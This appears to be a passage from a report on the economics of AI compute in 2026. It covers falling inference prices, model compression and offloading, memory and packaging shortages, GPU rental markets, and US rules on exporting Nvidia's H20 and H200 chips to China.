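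Other ways of measuring prices give much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to estimate that prices at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu's index tracks posted prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest option at each score, so a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model at a given score saves far more than one who does not. Declines also vary by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

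Zhu also repeated the estimate without benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the annual rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the measured decline. A benchmark can therefore be good enough to rank models but still give a poor estimate of how fast prices are falling. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* argues that tuning models to the tests cannot explain the whole fall that Epoch AI found. That seems right, because the fall was several hundredfold.

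### Training small models on large models' answers

Distillation is one reason small models catch up so fast. Engineers have a large model answer many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and train a smaller model to produce the same text. The small model can imitate worked solutions it would have struggled to produce on its own.

Distillation can improve a model without making it larger. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on answers from its much larger R1, and in January 2025 that model scored 62 percent. By May, a distilled model with only 8 billion parameters had reached 61 percent, and its weights needed about a quarter of the memory of the 32B models' weights.

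Distillation cannot remove the lag entirely, because someone has to build and run the large model first. The student model is also trained on the teacher's long reasoning, so it writes more tokens per answer than an ordinary model of its size. It scores better, but its answers take longer, especially on a slow machine.

### Fewer bits and fewer weights

Rounding weights to 4 bits usually costs little accuracy. Going further is harder, and Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, tested how much a model loses. They set half of the weights in each expert to zero, in a regular pattern that Nvidia's newest chips can skip, and stored the rest at 4 bits. They then adjusted the remaining weights so that each expert's output stayed close to the original. The result takes up less than 3 bits per original weight. The table shows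 how much of its average score on six benchmarks each model kept:

| Model | Parameters | 4 bits, all weights | 4 bits, half the weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 98.4% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 98.8% | 89.3% |

The smallest model lost the most, which is bad news for owners of cheap hardware. The 96 percent figure also makes the loss look smaller than it is. On a grade-school mathematics test, the compressed Kimi K2.5 got 88.7 percent right instead of 94.4, so it made about twice as many mistakes. Compression could hurt an agent that has to get dozens of steps right in a row much more than these short questions suggest, although Lee and colleagues' scores do not cover such work.

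A trillion-parameter model compressed to 2.75 bits per weight is still too large for one card. Kimi K2.5 would need about 340 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of ten RTX 5090s.

### Keeping the experts in ordinary memory

Another way around the memory limit is to keep the experts of a mixture-of-experts model in the computer's ordinary memory. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary memory at about $3 per gigabyte, against $30 for HBM. Ordinary memory is much slower, but a single user needs only a few of the experts for each token.

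Wang and colleagues built a workstation with two AMD server processors, 1.15 terabytes of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. During decode, the gaming cards handled the layers that every token uses, while the server processors ran the experts directly from memory. The workstation generated 21.5 tokens per second with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at its original 8-bit precision, and 22.4 tokens per second with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

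These speeds are plausible given the memory bandwidth. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 20 billion expert parameters per token, or 20 gigabytes at 8 bits. The workstation's memory can in theory deliver 1,228 gigabytes per second, so reading the experts alone would limit generation to about 60 tokens per second. The remaining layers and the coordination between chips take up much of the remaining time.

The server processors are too slow at arithmetic to run the experts for the thousands of tokens in a long prompt at once, so Wang and colleagues streamed the expert weights through the gaming cards during prefill. Together, the two cards could process more than 1,800 prompt tokens per second and start answering a 45,000-token prompt within 30 seconds.

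The setup barely reduced quality. Two models scored at most 1.2 percentage points below their official results on two knowledge benchmarks, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to small mismatches in settings. However, the setup can't serve many people at once. Two simultaneous requests raised total output to 33.6 tokens per second, but six raised it only to about 35, or fewer than 6 tokens per second each, because requests in such small batches share few experts.

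A cheaper variant does the arithmetic on the gaming card and copies experts to it as needed. *WiSP* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an older RTX 3090 with 24 gigabytes of memory and kept recently used experts on the card in case the next tokens needed them. Decoding was up to twice as fast as with the usual method of copying every expert in a layer, and the output was identical. Predicting which experts would come next and fetching them early did not help, because the connection between the card and the computer's main memory was already at capacity.

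Offloading made it possible to run the best open-weight models of 2025 on a workstation, but their successors are larger. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download and does not fit in the memory of Wang and colleagues' machine, which could run its predecessor, K2. Larger memory modules could hold K3, but generating each token requires reading about 106 gigabytes of weights, so with the same memory bandwidth the machine could generate at most 12 tokens per second.

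### Why efficiency also helps the leaders

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown examine this race between shrinking requirements and growing models. They describe two effects of the falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance as chips get cheaper and methods improve. More people can afford that level (the access effect), and everyone, including the companies with the largest budgets, can get better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

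The same reasoning applies to inference. Suppose a new method halves the computing needed to run any model. A university can now run a model that it previously lacked the computing power to run. A company with a thousand times as many accelerators as the university keeps that advantage, because it can now run twice as many copies as before or have each copy do twice as much reasoning per problem. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors will tend to discover new capabilities first, and that governments can use the time before those capabilities spread to prepare defenses.

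Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, doubts that cheap inference will close the gap between countries. A government that can afford to use another country's model has not gained the ability to train one, and it may trade its dependence on foreign hardware for dependence on a foreign service.

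Some versions of the objection hold despite the performance effect. If a model above some fixed level could help an amateur make a weapon, the leading companies' better models would do little to reduce the danger unless the companies used them for defense. In this case the access effect matters most, and a chip shortage only delays the danger. In a military or commercial rivalry, each side cares more about its relative position, and a shortage can keep one side behind for as long as more computing power keeps bringing better results.

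### Reasoning and agents use up the savings

Cheaper tokens do not make a task cheaper if it needs many more of them. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes how reasoning models get better results when users spend more on running them. Epoch AI reports that the average output length of reasoning models has been growing 5-fold per year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models. At that rate, an average answer from a reasoning model would cost 2.5 times as much each year even if the price per token halved annually.

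Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. In contrast, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that the length of the tasks models can complete had kept doubling about every three months, even when it excluded models that cost more than a strict limit. Redwood warns that models may mostly succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the costs look too low.

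Agents, which work through many steps with little supervision, also need more memory than chatbots. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real coding sessions of up to 200 turns. Requests average about 27,000 input tokens, and some contain 131,000. The average alone is more than three times the length that Epoch AI allowed for a whole conversation on a gaming card. According to SemiAnalysis, the caches for such long sessions strain even the HBM on data-center accelerators, so operators have to move some caches to slower memory.

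Demand has grown faster than these efficiency gains can offset. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens is growing 3- to 4-fold per year, while demand is growing about 10-fold. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a newer finding that capacity for serving agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as raw computing capacity. Even with this gain from better memory and links between chips, capacity grew less than half as much as estimated demand.

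### One workstation and one rack

The benchmark from Artificial Analysis counts how many agents a system can run at once at a given speed, so it can be used to compare a machine under a desk with one in a data center. The slowest tier for DeepSeek V4 Pro requires 20 tokens per second in at least three-quarters of requests, and the first token within 10 seconds in 95 percent of them.

Wang and colleagues' workstation can write 21.5 tokens per second for one agent. With two agents, each gets only about 17, so by this standard the workstation supports one. Running nonstop, it would produce about 1.9 million tokens a day (21.5 × 86,400 seconds). It would also have to keep earlier text in its cache, because reading an average 27,000-token request from scratch would take about 15 seconds.

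For the data center, Wccftech, a hardware news site, reports 57.5 agents per GPU on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack. NVIDIA puts 72 GPUs in each rack, which makes 57.5 × 72 = 4,140 agents. If each of them writes 20 tokens per second without pause, the rack produces about 7.2 billion tokens per day:

| | Workstation | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 2 gaming cards | 72 data-center GPUs |
| Model tested | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
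| Agents working at once | 1 | about 4,140 |
| Tokens written per day | 1.9 million | about 7.2 billion |

The comparison is rough because the models differ, and real agents spend some of their time waiting for other software. The rack may also run more agents than this. Forkast, another news site, gives it 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second, compared with Wccftech's figure of about 61,400. At the same power per GPU, that would be about 6,200 agents per rack. Older data-center chips run far fewer agents. Wccftech's figure for the H200 is 1.4 per GPU, or about 11 for an eight-GPU server.

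Controls on data-center chips therefore hardly affect someone who needs only one agent, but a company or government that wants thousands cannot easily get around them by buying workstations. Matching even the lower figure for one rack would take more than 8,000 gaming cards and nearly 5 petabytes of ordinary memory.

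## The shortage of memory, packaging and power, and who is served first

An American company can buy a GB300 rack without an export license, but it still has to compete with other buyers to get it. In 2026, nearly everything needed to build or run an accelerator was in short supply, from processors and memory to electrical transformers. Any estimate of what export controls achieve has to account for this shortage, because even Google and Amazon cannot get enough of the chips that a Chinese company without a license is trying to buy.

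### From the wafer to the power line

Production of an accelerator begins at TSMC, which prints the processor's circuits on silicon wafers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's most advanced production processes, 3nm and 2nm, were both short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia and Apple had most of that capacity, so AI companies were competing with a phone maker for wafers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says that TSMC may charge 5 to 10 percent more for advanced wafers in 2027. Some costs could rise by as much as 25 percent for customers who want more than their original allocation.

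The processor then needs memory. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers, and also HBM, which is made of stacked DRAM chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026) explains that a gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly four times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so every production line that switches to HBM makes ordinary memory scarcer. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts projected a further rise of 58 to 63 percent in the second, which would bring prices to about three times their level at the start of the year.

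The memory shortage also affects people who try to avoid data-center chips. One workstation that ran DeepSeek-R1 from ordinary memory had 1.15 terabytes, which its designers priced at about $3 per gigabyte, or $3,500 in total. By May, contract prices had reached $12 to $16 per gigabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. At those prices, the same memory would cost between $14,000 and $18,000.

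SK hynix has nearly half of the HBM market and says demand is twice what it can deliver (Mediafax, *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta*, 2026). In its third-quarter results, SK hynix (2026) predicted that the memory shortage would last through 2030. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets, expects the HBM shortage to last at least until the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, 2026). SK hynix has an interest in making customers worry about supply, but its operating margin rose from 47 to 80 percent in a year, which would be very hard to achieve if memory were plentiful.

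TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and the HBM. Its process, CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), places them side by side on a layer of very fine wiring so data can move between them fast enough. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC is reportedly considering a price increase of up to 20 percent. It cannot expand quickly because new equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, compared with three to six months before. Testing also slows production. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the older Hopper chips, and that the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long.

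Finished accelerators also need electricity, and the equipment that supplies it can take longer to arrive than the chips. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post on the International Energy Agency's findings, gives lead times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the IEA wrote that planned data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and that some of them will never be built. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA also found shortages of advanced packaging, memory chips and power equipment, and expects them to persist "in the coming years". The IEA still expects data centers to double their electricity use by 2030, but would have forecast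 more without these bottlenecks.

Some developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6. The IEA calculates that a reliable gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center uses, and orders for gas turbines had already risen by 70 percent in 2025. Developers who choose on-site gas may therefore have to wait for turbines instead.

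### What a server and a rack cost

A server with eight B300s, the smallest Nvidia server that can hold Kimi K3, cost about $550,000 in the United States in April 2026, up from about $500,000 in late 2025. Industry sources gave these figures to Reuters, whose report The Standard published as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026). Over the same months, the price in China rose from about 4 million yuan to 7 million, or $1 million. At that exchange rate, Chinese buyers had been paying about 14 percent more than Americans, and by April they were paying over 80 percent more. The 10 percent increase in the United States is a rough measure of how much the general shortage raised the price. Most of the extra increase in China probably came from export controls and a crackdown on smuggling, although Chinese demand was also growing quickly.

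Estimates for a 72-GPU rack vary more. In May, the investment bank Morgan Stanley put the GB300 rack at about $4 million and its successor, the Vera Rubin rack, at $7.8 million, with memory making up a quarter of the cost. In June, the research firm Bernstein estimated $9.1 million for the Vera Rubin rack, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Bernstein's estimate is higher mainly because the firm assumes 2027 memory prices. It expects the price of the newest HBM to rise from $16.60 to about $53 per gigabyte, which alone would add about $750,000 to a rack with 20.7 terabytes.

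The new rack is better value for buyers who need more arithmetic than for those who need more memory. Bernstein credits it with 3.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic of a Blackwell rack, so each unit of arithmetic would cost about a third less even at $9.1 million. But both racks have up to 288 gigabytes of HBM per GPU. An operator who needs room for many long conversations would pay more than twice as much for the same amount of memory, although the newer memory is faster.

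Prices are still rising. Nvidia's large customers have learned that servers shipped from early 2027 will in many cases cost over 15 percent more, according to *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. An increase of that size would add more than $600,000 to the price of a $4 million rack.

A buyer who wants only one server may hardly notice the shortage, apart from the price. Supermicro's online store page *SYS-822GS-NB3RT-01-G2 8U Rackmount X14 DP Gold Series GPU SuperServer* lists a machine with eight B300s as in stock, with an estimated lead time of two to three weeks after the company verifies the order. Actual delivery depends on the quantity, according to the page.

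Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $47 billion, including $32 billion for the racks. Spread over six years, the investment costs $7.9 billion a year, compared with about $1.3 billion a year for electricity, even at a high price per kilowatt-hour. An operator whose chips sit idle for lack of a grid connection therefore loses far more than it would spend on power, which explains the interest in expensive on-site gas.

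### Rents that rise as the chips age

The price of renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Accelerators normally become cheaper to rent as newer ones arrive, and until late 2025 most people in the business expected the price of the H100, launched in 2022, to drop considerably once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips became common. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers for this price index. It also arranges some deals between them, so it knows the market well but has a financial interest in it.

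SemiAnalysis attributes the increase partly to demand from coding agents, image and video generators, and users of open-weight models. Supply also suffered when memory became expensive. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned purchases. By spring, half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 Hopper chips had none left, and customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

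Rents kept rising after that, and by October they were up 160 percent since January for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Short-term prices can move much faster. The spot price of a B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 per hour within six weeks in the spring, according to the investor and blogger Tunguz (2026).

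The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices, which customers pay without a long commitment, on October 1. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the old and new hourly rates, from which the monthly cost of eight GPUs follows:

| GPU | Before October 1 | From October 1 | Eight GPUs for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | about $26,300 |
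| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | about $31,500 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | about $49,600 |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | about $55,500 |

At the new rate, renting eight B300s for ten months would cost as much as buying the $550,000 server. The owner also has to pay for power, space and staff, but buying should still be cheaper within a couple of years for a company with enough money and steady work for the machine. A startup without the money has to keep renting.

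### Who gets served first

Large customers reserve much of the scarce supply years in advance, so it never reaches the open market. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 of these customers, typically for five years, at prices that can move within an agreed range. The agreements cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029 if deals still being negotiated are included, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

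The rental market works similarly. AI labs dominate contracts of four to five years, in which a single customer may take 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity, or about 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs. Smaller companies usually sign for one to three years, but providers can now demand longer terms and larger advance payments. CoreWeave, one of the "neoclouds" whose main business is renting out GPUs, raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum term from one year to three, according to Tunguz. A startup with eighteen months of cash cannot responsibly sign a three-year contract, even if it can afford the hourly rate.

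A long contract also helps the provider pay for the chips. A neocloud borrows most of the money and shows the lender its customer's promise to pay rent. Nebius borrowed about $775 million in July against its installed GPUs and customer contracts. But a lender may doubt that a young AI lab can keep paying for five years. SemiAnalysis describes a common solution, called a backstop, in which a large cloud company rents the capacity from the neocloud and then rents it to the lab. The neocloud can borrow cheaply because the lender relies on the cloud company's credit, and the cloud company keeps part of the revenue. The arrangement resembles vendor financing, in which a seller lends customers the money to buy its products. In both cases, a buyer with little credit gets chips if a richer company decides it is worth supporting.

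These shortages favor companies that are already large. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in its own TPU chips. These shares are based on each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so they are a less reliable measure of who has the memory to serve large models. Nvidia gets about half of its data-center revenue from its four or five largest customers.

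Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. It estimates that the two companies and Elon Musk's xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depend on suppliers, some of which, Google above all, sell competing models.

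### American labs run short too

These developers could not get all the computing power they wanted in 2026. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described "some very tough trades" over projects the company was not pursuing because it lacked computing power. Tunguz also blames the shortage for canceled products at OpenAI and outages at Anthropic. In April, Anthropic limited its newest model to about forty organizations, but this is weaker evidence of a shortage because Tunguz attributes the limit to security as well as capacity.

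Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled within a quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion, according to SemiAnalysis. Memory alone takes a year or more to arrive, so no company could have ordered enough hardware in time for such growth.

Companies that own their chips are also short of computing power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has more AI computing power than anyone else, but it called itself "supply constrained" in its second-quarter results. Tunguz reported in August that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said the company would be unable to meet all demand in 2026, and probably in 2027.

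Moonshot's decision to stop selling subscriptions in July is therefore weak evidence on its own that export controls work, because any lab might have run out of capacity after such a popular release. But an American lab can sign a five-year contract and wait for the next Blackwell cluster, while Moonshot also needs a government's permission. As long as memory and packaging limit how many accelerators the industry can make, Nvidia can usually sell a chip barred from China to a customer elsewhere, so export controls do more to change who gets the chips than to reduce how many there are.

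### Will the shortage ease?

High prices have led suppliers to add capacity. SK hynix plans to bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026 and to put the first phase of its Yongin plant into full operation in 2027. TSMC could more than double its packaging capacity, from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to a target of 227,000 in 2027, according to industry estimates in Tom's Hardware. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a slightly more cautious figure.

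The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need an average of 180,000 packaging wafers a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If TSMC adds capacity steadily over the year and reaches its target in December, it will average about 167,000 wafers a month. That is too few for the year as a whole, but monthly capacity would reach 180,000 by the autumn. Packaging could then stop being a bottleneck, unless demand outruns the forecast again. By July 2026, TSMC already expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. Extra packaging capacity would also be of little use without HBM to put in the packages.

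The large companies' own chips are a less promising remedy. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips let their owners avoid Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent, but they need memory from the same three suppliers, and most are made in the same TSMC factories. DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek, whose demand is growing with Google's TPUs, to need 393,000 packaging wafers in 2027, nearly as many as the 400,000 that Nvidia will add. Intel may provide some relief, as it is due to package part of Amazon's Trainium 3 output from the first half of 2027 and a future TPU from 2028.

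Investors, meanwhile, have begun to worry about excess capacity. By November 2026, a fund that holds neocloud shares had lost more than 43 percent of its value that year. The sell-off reflected doubts about whether AI could earn back what companies were spending on it, and about how much the neoclouds had borrowed. But if there were already too many accelerators, rents should have been falling, and the October figures, published during the sell-off, showed H200 and B200 rents at more than double their January level.

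The investors may still be right. Rents reflect how scarce chips are today, while share prices depend on profits several years away, and the memory industry has often built too much after a boom. A fall in share prices can also bring on a glut sooner by cutting demand. The IEA points out that data centers have become too expensive for technology companies to fund themselves, so construction depends on lenders and shareholders. If they lose confidence, orders for chips will fall and the queues will shorten. The neoclouds, which rely most on debt, would probably have to stop buying first, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could then hold an even larger share of the world's accelerators.

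## The H20 and H200: which chips China may buy

In late 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that was weak at training models but good at running them. American officials have disagreed ever since about whether China should have such chips. The US government first let Nvidia sell the H20 freely, then required a license, then granted licenses in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic performance. By December, few H200s had reached mainland China, mostly because the Chinese government would not let them in.

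### A chip designed to fit under the limit

Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with the Biden administration's rules, as Fortune (2025) notes. Those rules measured a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which counts arithmetic and ignores memory. Nvidia kept the basic design of the H100, cut its peak speed to 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and gave it more and faster memory. That gives the H20 a TPP just under 2,400:

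TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

A chip with that score is not controlled if its performance density is below 3.2. The H20's processor has the same area as the H100's, about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 2.9.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, original version | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H20, later version | 2,368 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
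| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B300 | about 54,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP and about 4 percent of the B300's. But even the original version reads memory nearly a fifth faster than an H100. Memory bandwidth limits decode speed, so an H20 can generate an answer for a single user faster than an H100, which the rule kept out of China. The H20 is much worse for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic. A company would need nearly 6,700 H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s.

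### What engineers got out of the H20

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, an engineering study from August 2026, shows how well the H20 can still run a large new model. With help from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, the engineers served a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters on servers with eight H20s each. They used the 96-gigabyte version for prefill and the 141-gigabyte version for decode, which has to keep users' caches for longer. They stored the experts' weights at 4 bits but did the calculations at 8, because the H20 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

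To measure the speed for one user, they sent ten prompts of about 262,000 tokens to a single server, one at a time, and used speculative decoding to generate 4,096 tokens in reply to each. The server generated 271 tokens per second, compared with a published 383.7 for the B300. On paper, the B300 has 45.6 times the peak arithmetic and 1.67 times the memory bandwidth, but it was only 1.42 times as fast.

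The factor of 45.6 compares the B300's 4-bit speed with the H20's 8-bit speed, the formats the two chips used. The ratio of their TPPs is half as large because TPP gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one.

The test somewhat favors the H20. The B300 figure comes from a different publication, and LMSYS compared the best result for each chip. With prompts of a million tokens, the H20 server slowed to 183 tokens per second and had room for only one request. Still, a small gap is to be expected, because decoding for a single user leaves most of the B300's extra arithmetic capacity idle.

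### Why one request is a poor test

Batching many users' requests puts that idle arithmetic to use. The H20 with 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth can read 9.6 trillion 4-bit weights per second, and the B300 can read 16 trillion. Each weight takes two operations per token. Dividing the peak arithmetic by these numbers gives the batch size at which arithmetic replaces memory as the limit:

H20: 296 ÷ (2 × 9.6) ≈ 15 tokens per weight read

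B300: 13,500 ÷ (2 × 16) ≈ 420 tokens per weight read

Up to about 15 tokens, an H20 can serve additional users at little extra cost. Beyond that, each new user slows down the others, while a B300 can keep adding users until it reaches about 420. Real systems do not follow these figures exactly, since they also have to read caches and move data between chips, but LMSYS's measurements follow the same pattern. On 16 H20s with prompts of 8,000 tokens, output per chip rose as follows:

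| Requests per chip | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 77 |
| 8 | 399 | 50 |
| 16 | 582 | 36 |
| 32 | 762 | 24 |

The first eightfold increase in requests raised output fivefold, but the last doubling raised it by less than a third. At 32 requests per chip, a server with eight H20s generated about 6,100 tokens per second in total.

LMSYS gives no B300 figures for total output, but the agent benchmark described earlier is a rough substitute because it also used DeepSeek V4 Pro. In that benchmark, Nvidia's GB300 rack supported 57.5 coding agents per GPU, about 40 times as many as the H200's 1.4, partly because fast links connect the rack's 72 GPUs. The later H20 would probably do no better than the H200, because it has the same memory and much less computing power.

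The H20's weakness is clearest in prefill, the stage when a model reads the prompt. A server with eight H20s read at most 8,450 prompt tokens per second. A million-token prompt took 43.7 seconds on 32 chips and 79 seconds on 16. LMSYS did not test prefill on the B300, but if both chips used the same share of their peak speed, the B300 would be about 46 times as fast with 4-bit arithmetic and 15 times as fast with 8-bit.

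For a coding agent, the speed of reading prompts matters more than the speed of writing answers. In the sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded with Kimi K3, the median turn had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Even if 95 percent of the input came from the cache, the chips would still have to read 7,100 new tokens. At the speeds LMSYS measured for prompts of about that length, one H20 would take nearly seven seconds to read them and less than one second to write the answer. An operator would need about eight H20s reading prompts for every one writing answers. The H20 is therefore a good inference chip for chatbots that write long answers to short questions, but a poor one for the agents that drove demand in 2026.

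### The license requirement of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, according to an Nvidia securities filing. Officials were concerned that Chinese buyers would use such chips in a supercomputer. They had left memory out of the 2023 thresholds, which allowed the H20, but now used it to restrict the chip. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that AMD's MI308 also needed a license.

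Nvidia (2025) had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and expected to lose another $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

The government reversed its decision within months. In July, as part of a truce in its trade war with China, it signaled that it would allow H20 sales again. According to Fortune (2025), the administration announced in August that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. The payment does not keep the chips out of military supercomputers, so the arrangement makes sense only if officials had decided that the risk was small or that the truce was worth the risk.

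The licenses led to very few sales. Nvidia later reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under them, just over 1 percent of what it had sold in the weeks before the April requirement. The Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it in late August, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*. In September, China's internet regulator ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had also designed for China (The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*).

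### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the U.S. government. Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Nvidia planned to charge about $27,000 per chip. A module of eight would cost around 1.5 million yuan, 25 percent more than eight H20s had cost, and could do more than six times as many calculations per second.

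The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The text in the Federal Register (2026) replaces the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both tests, with 15,832 and 4,800. The H20 does too, but Nvidia's B200 and B300 fail both. To qualify for the review, an exporter has to meet these conditions:

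| Subject | What the exporter must show |
|---|---|
| American supply | The sale will not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity from such orders |
| Volume | Exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of shipments to US customers |
| End users | No military, military-intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or use them remotely |
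| Cloud customers | A list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places |
| Model weights | Cloud providers and their customers will not pass weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission |
| Security | The buyer's procedures for screening customers and its physical security |
| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States will check every shipment, at least by sampling, before it leaves |

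The introduction to the rule states the 50 percent limit in units, while the regulation itself states it in total TPP. For a single chip model, the two methods give the same answer. To fill Chinese orders for two million H200s, Nvidia would need to have shipped four million to US customers.

The condition on American supply covers delays to any of the exporter's advanced chips, not just the H200. Large American companies complained throughout 2026 that they could not get enough chips, so the condition, read literally, might have ruled out most sales.

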